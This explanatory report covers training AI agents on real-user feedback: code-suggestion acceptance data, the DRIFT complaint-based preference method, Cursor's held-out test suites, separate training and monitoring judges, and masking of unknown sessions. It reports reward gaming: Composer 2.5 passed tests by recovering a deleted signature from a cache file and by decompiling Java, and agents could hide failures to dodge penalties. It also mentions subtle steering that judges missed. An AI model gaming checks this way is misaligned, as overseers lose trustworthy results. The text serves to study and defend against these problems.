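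Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Users outside the company, whose sessions were not in the training data, accepted 37.55% of the new model's suggestions, compared with 25.01% of the old model's. Results on an offline test of Python code also improved overall as the number of training examples increased from 30,000 to 200,000.

Users can accept incorrect suggestions, and a model can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer doubtful ones. Dong and colleagues taught their model when not to make a suggestion. The share of users' code that the model wrote is harder to raise this way, and it rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company. Because both measures improved, withholding suggestions can't account for the whole gain.

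The feedback in *Echo* is much more informative than a rating because a correction contains the right answer. Programmers also have a reason to make good corrections, since their code has to run. Scale helped partly by letting the researchers discard most of the data. The service handled about 2.7 million requests a day, and the main training set had only 50,000 examples, less than 2% of one day's requests. A model cut each example to a length that a person could check in seconds, and automatic checks removed invalid code, passwords and contradictory cases.

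Dong and colleagues acknowledge that programmers sometimes leave a quick workaround in place, which the model then learns as the right answer. The researchers also haven't yet applied the method to agents that take many steps. When work lasts for days, it is hard to tell which suggestion contributed to the final result.

#### Learning from dissatisfaction

In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used complaints instead of corrections. GPT-4 had found dissatisfaction in about 12% of a public collection of 88,920 chatbot conversations, and satisfaction in only 5%. For each reply that disappointed a user, the team gave the model being trained the user's complaint and instructed it to write a better reply. They then trained the model to prefer its new reply to the old one.

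| Measure | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildBench, a test based on real user requests | 48.7 to 51.7 | 55.1 to 58.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, share of comparisons won | 37.7% to 46.6% | 36.7% to 48.8% |
| The same share, adjusted for length | 39.7% to 42.7% | 43.6% to 45.4% |

The adjusted gains are much smaller, so longer answers probably explain part of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2. Nobody checked whether each new reply was better than the one it replaced. If GPT-4 misclassified a user's message as a complaint, training would have pushed the model away from a good answer. The average improvement suggests such cases didn't outweigh the rest.

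A rival method, which used replies that satisfied users as the preferred examples, lowered the smaller model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 37.9 after two rounds. It did even worse on a second dataset, where GPT-4 had scored the answers and no real users were involved. *DRIFT* raised the WildBench score on that dataset too, by 2.3 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. Much of its advantage may therefore come from how it builds the pairs, rather than from complaints being more informative than praise. Wang and colleagues found no increase in toxic output or in successful attempts to get around the model's safety training, but they didn't test the models with live users.

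Composer's live results are more modest. In an A/B test, the share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are a safeguard because people with work to do notice when a model cheats, and each exploit they notice helps reveal a flaw to fix.

That argument is convincing for faults that users notice. A programmer sees a broken tool call or an unnecessary question within minutes, but an airline customer who gets a false confirmation may not notice until the day of the flight, long after the agent was rewarded. Noisy feedback is most useful where users can see the result, have a reason to correct it and do so soon.

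### Keeping training and monitoring apart

A held-out measure is one that is never used in the rewards or to choose training examples. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes a test suite of real tasks from Cursor's engineers, each paired with the code they finally committed. Cursor combines this suite with experiments on live traffic and looks for several measures that move together instead of relying on one. The live experiments catch cases where the agent's work passes a grader but developers find it worse to use.

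Such a suite needs to be replaced regularly. Cursor refreshes its tasks every few months as developers change how they use agents, and Jain warns against comparing scores from different versions. Repeated use also makes a test less reliable. With a new candidate every five hours, a team could test about 34 in a week. If all 34 were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 1.5 points, the highest score would be about three points too high. The airline should therefore confirm the winner on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

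Having people read a random sample of sessions also gives independent evidence, but it is slow. Reading 200 sessions at 20 minutes each takes 67 hours, and if 10% are bad, the estimate of that share still has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Outcome checks make better rewards than ratings because an agent can't change the flight recorded in a booking database through persuasive wording alone. It may still find an unwanted way to pass the check. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on tasks in which it had to rebuild a deleted feature until the tests passed. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a supplier's interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents. The airline should therefore withhold the reward from any session that breaks a hard constraint, and someone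 should read a sample of the sessions with the highest rewards.

Using separate judges for training and monitoring prevents the agent from learning the monitoring judge's particular weaknesses. The airline has to pay for both judges and test each against human labels, and it should repeat those tests after every major round of training. Both judges may also miss the same problems. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, model judges detected open encouragement of harm but often missed the subtle steering in the booking conversations, and a second judge of the same kind would probably have missed it too.

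Masking leaves sessions labeled unknown out of training, so they neither reward nor penalize the agent. This is better than guessing, because if the airline counted every silent customer as satisfied, it would reward the agent for sessions in which people gave up. The unknown sessions should still count in the denominator of the reported success rate.

But masking creates the same loophole as Composer's discarded tool calls, since an agent can avoid penalties by making its failures impossible to judge. Masking can also leave the agent training mostly on easy requests if hard ones more often end without a clear result. The airline can limit both problems by masking a session only when evidence is missing for a reason outside the agent's control, such as a database outage. It can investigate a random sample of the other unknown sessions and use those labels in training. If the share of unknown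 sessions rises from 15% to 25% after a round of training, the airline should find out why before it trusts any improvement in the remaining sessions.
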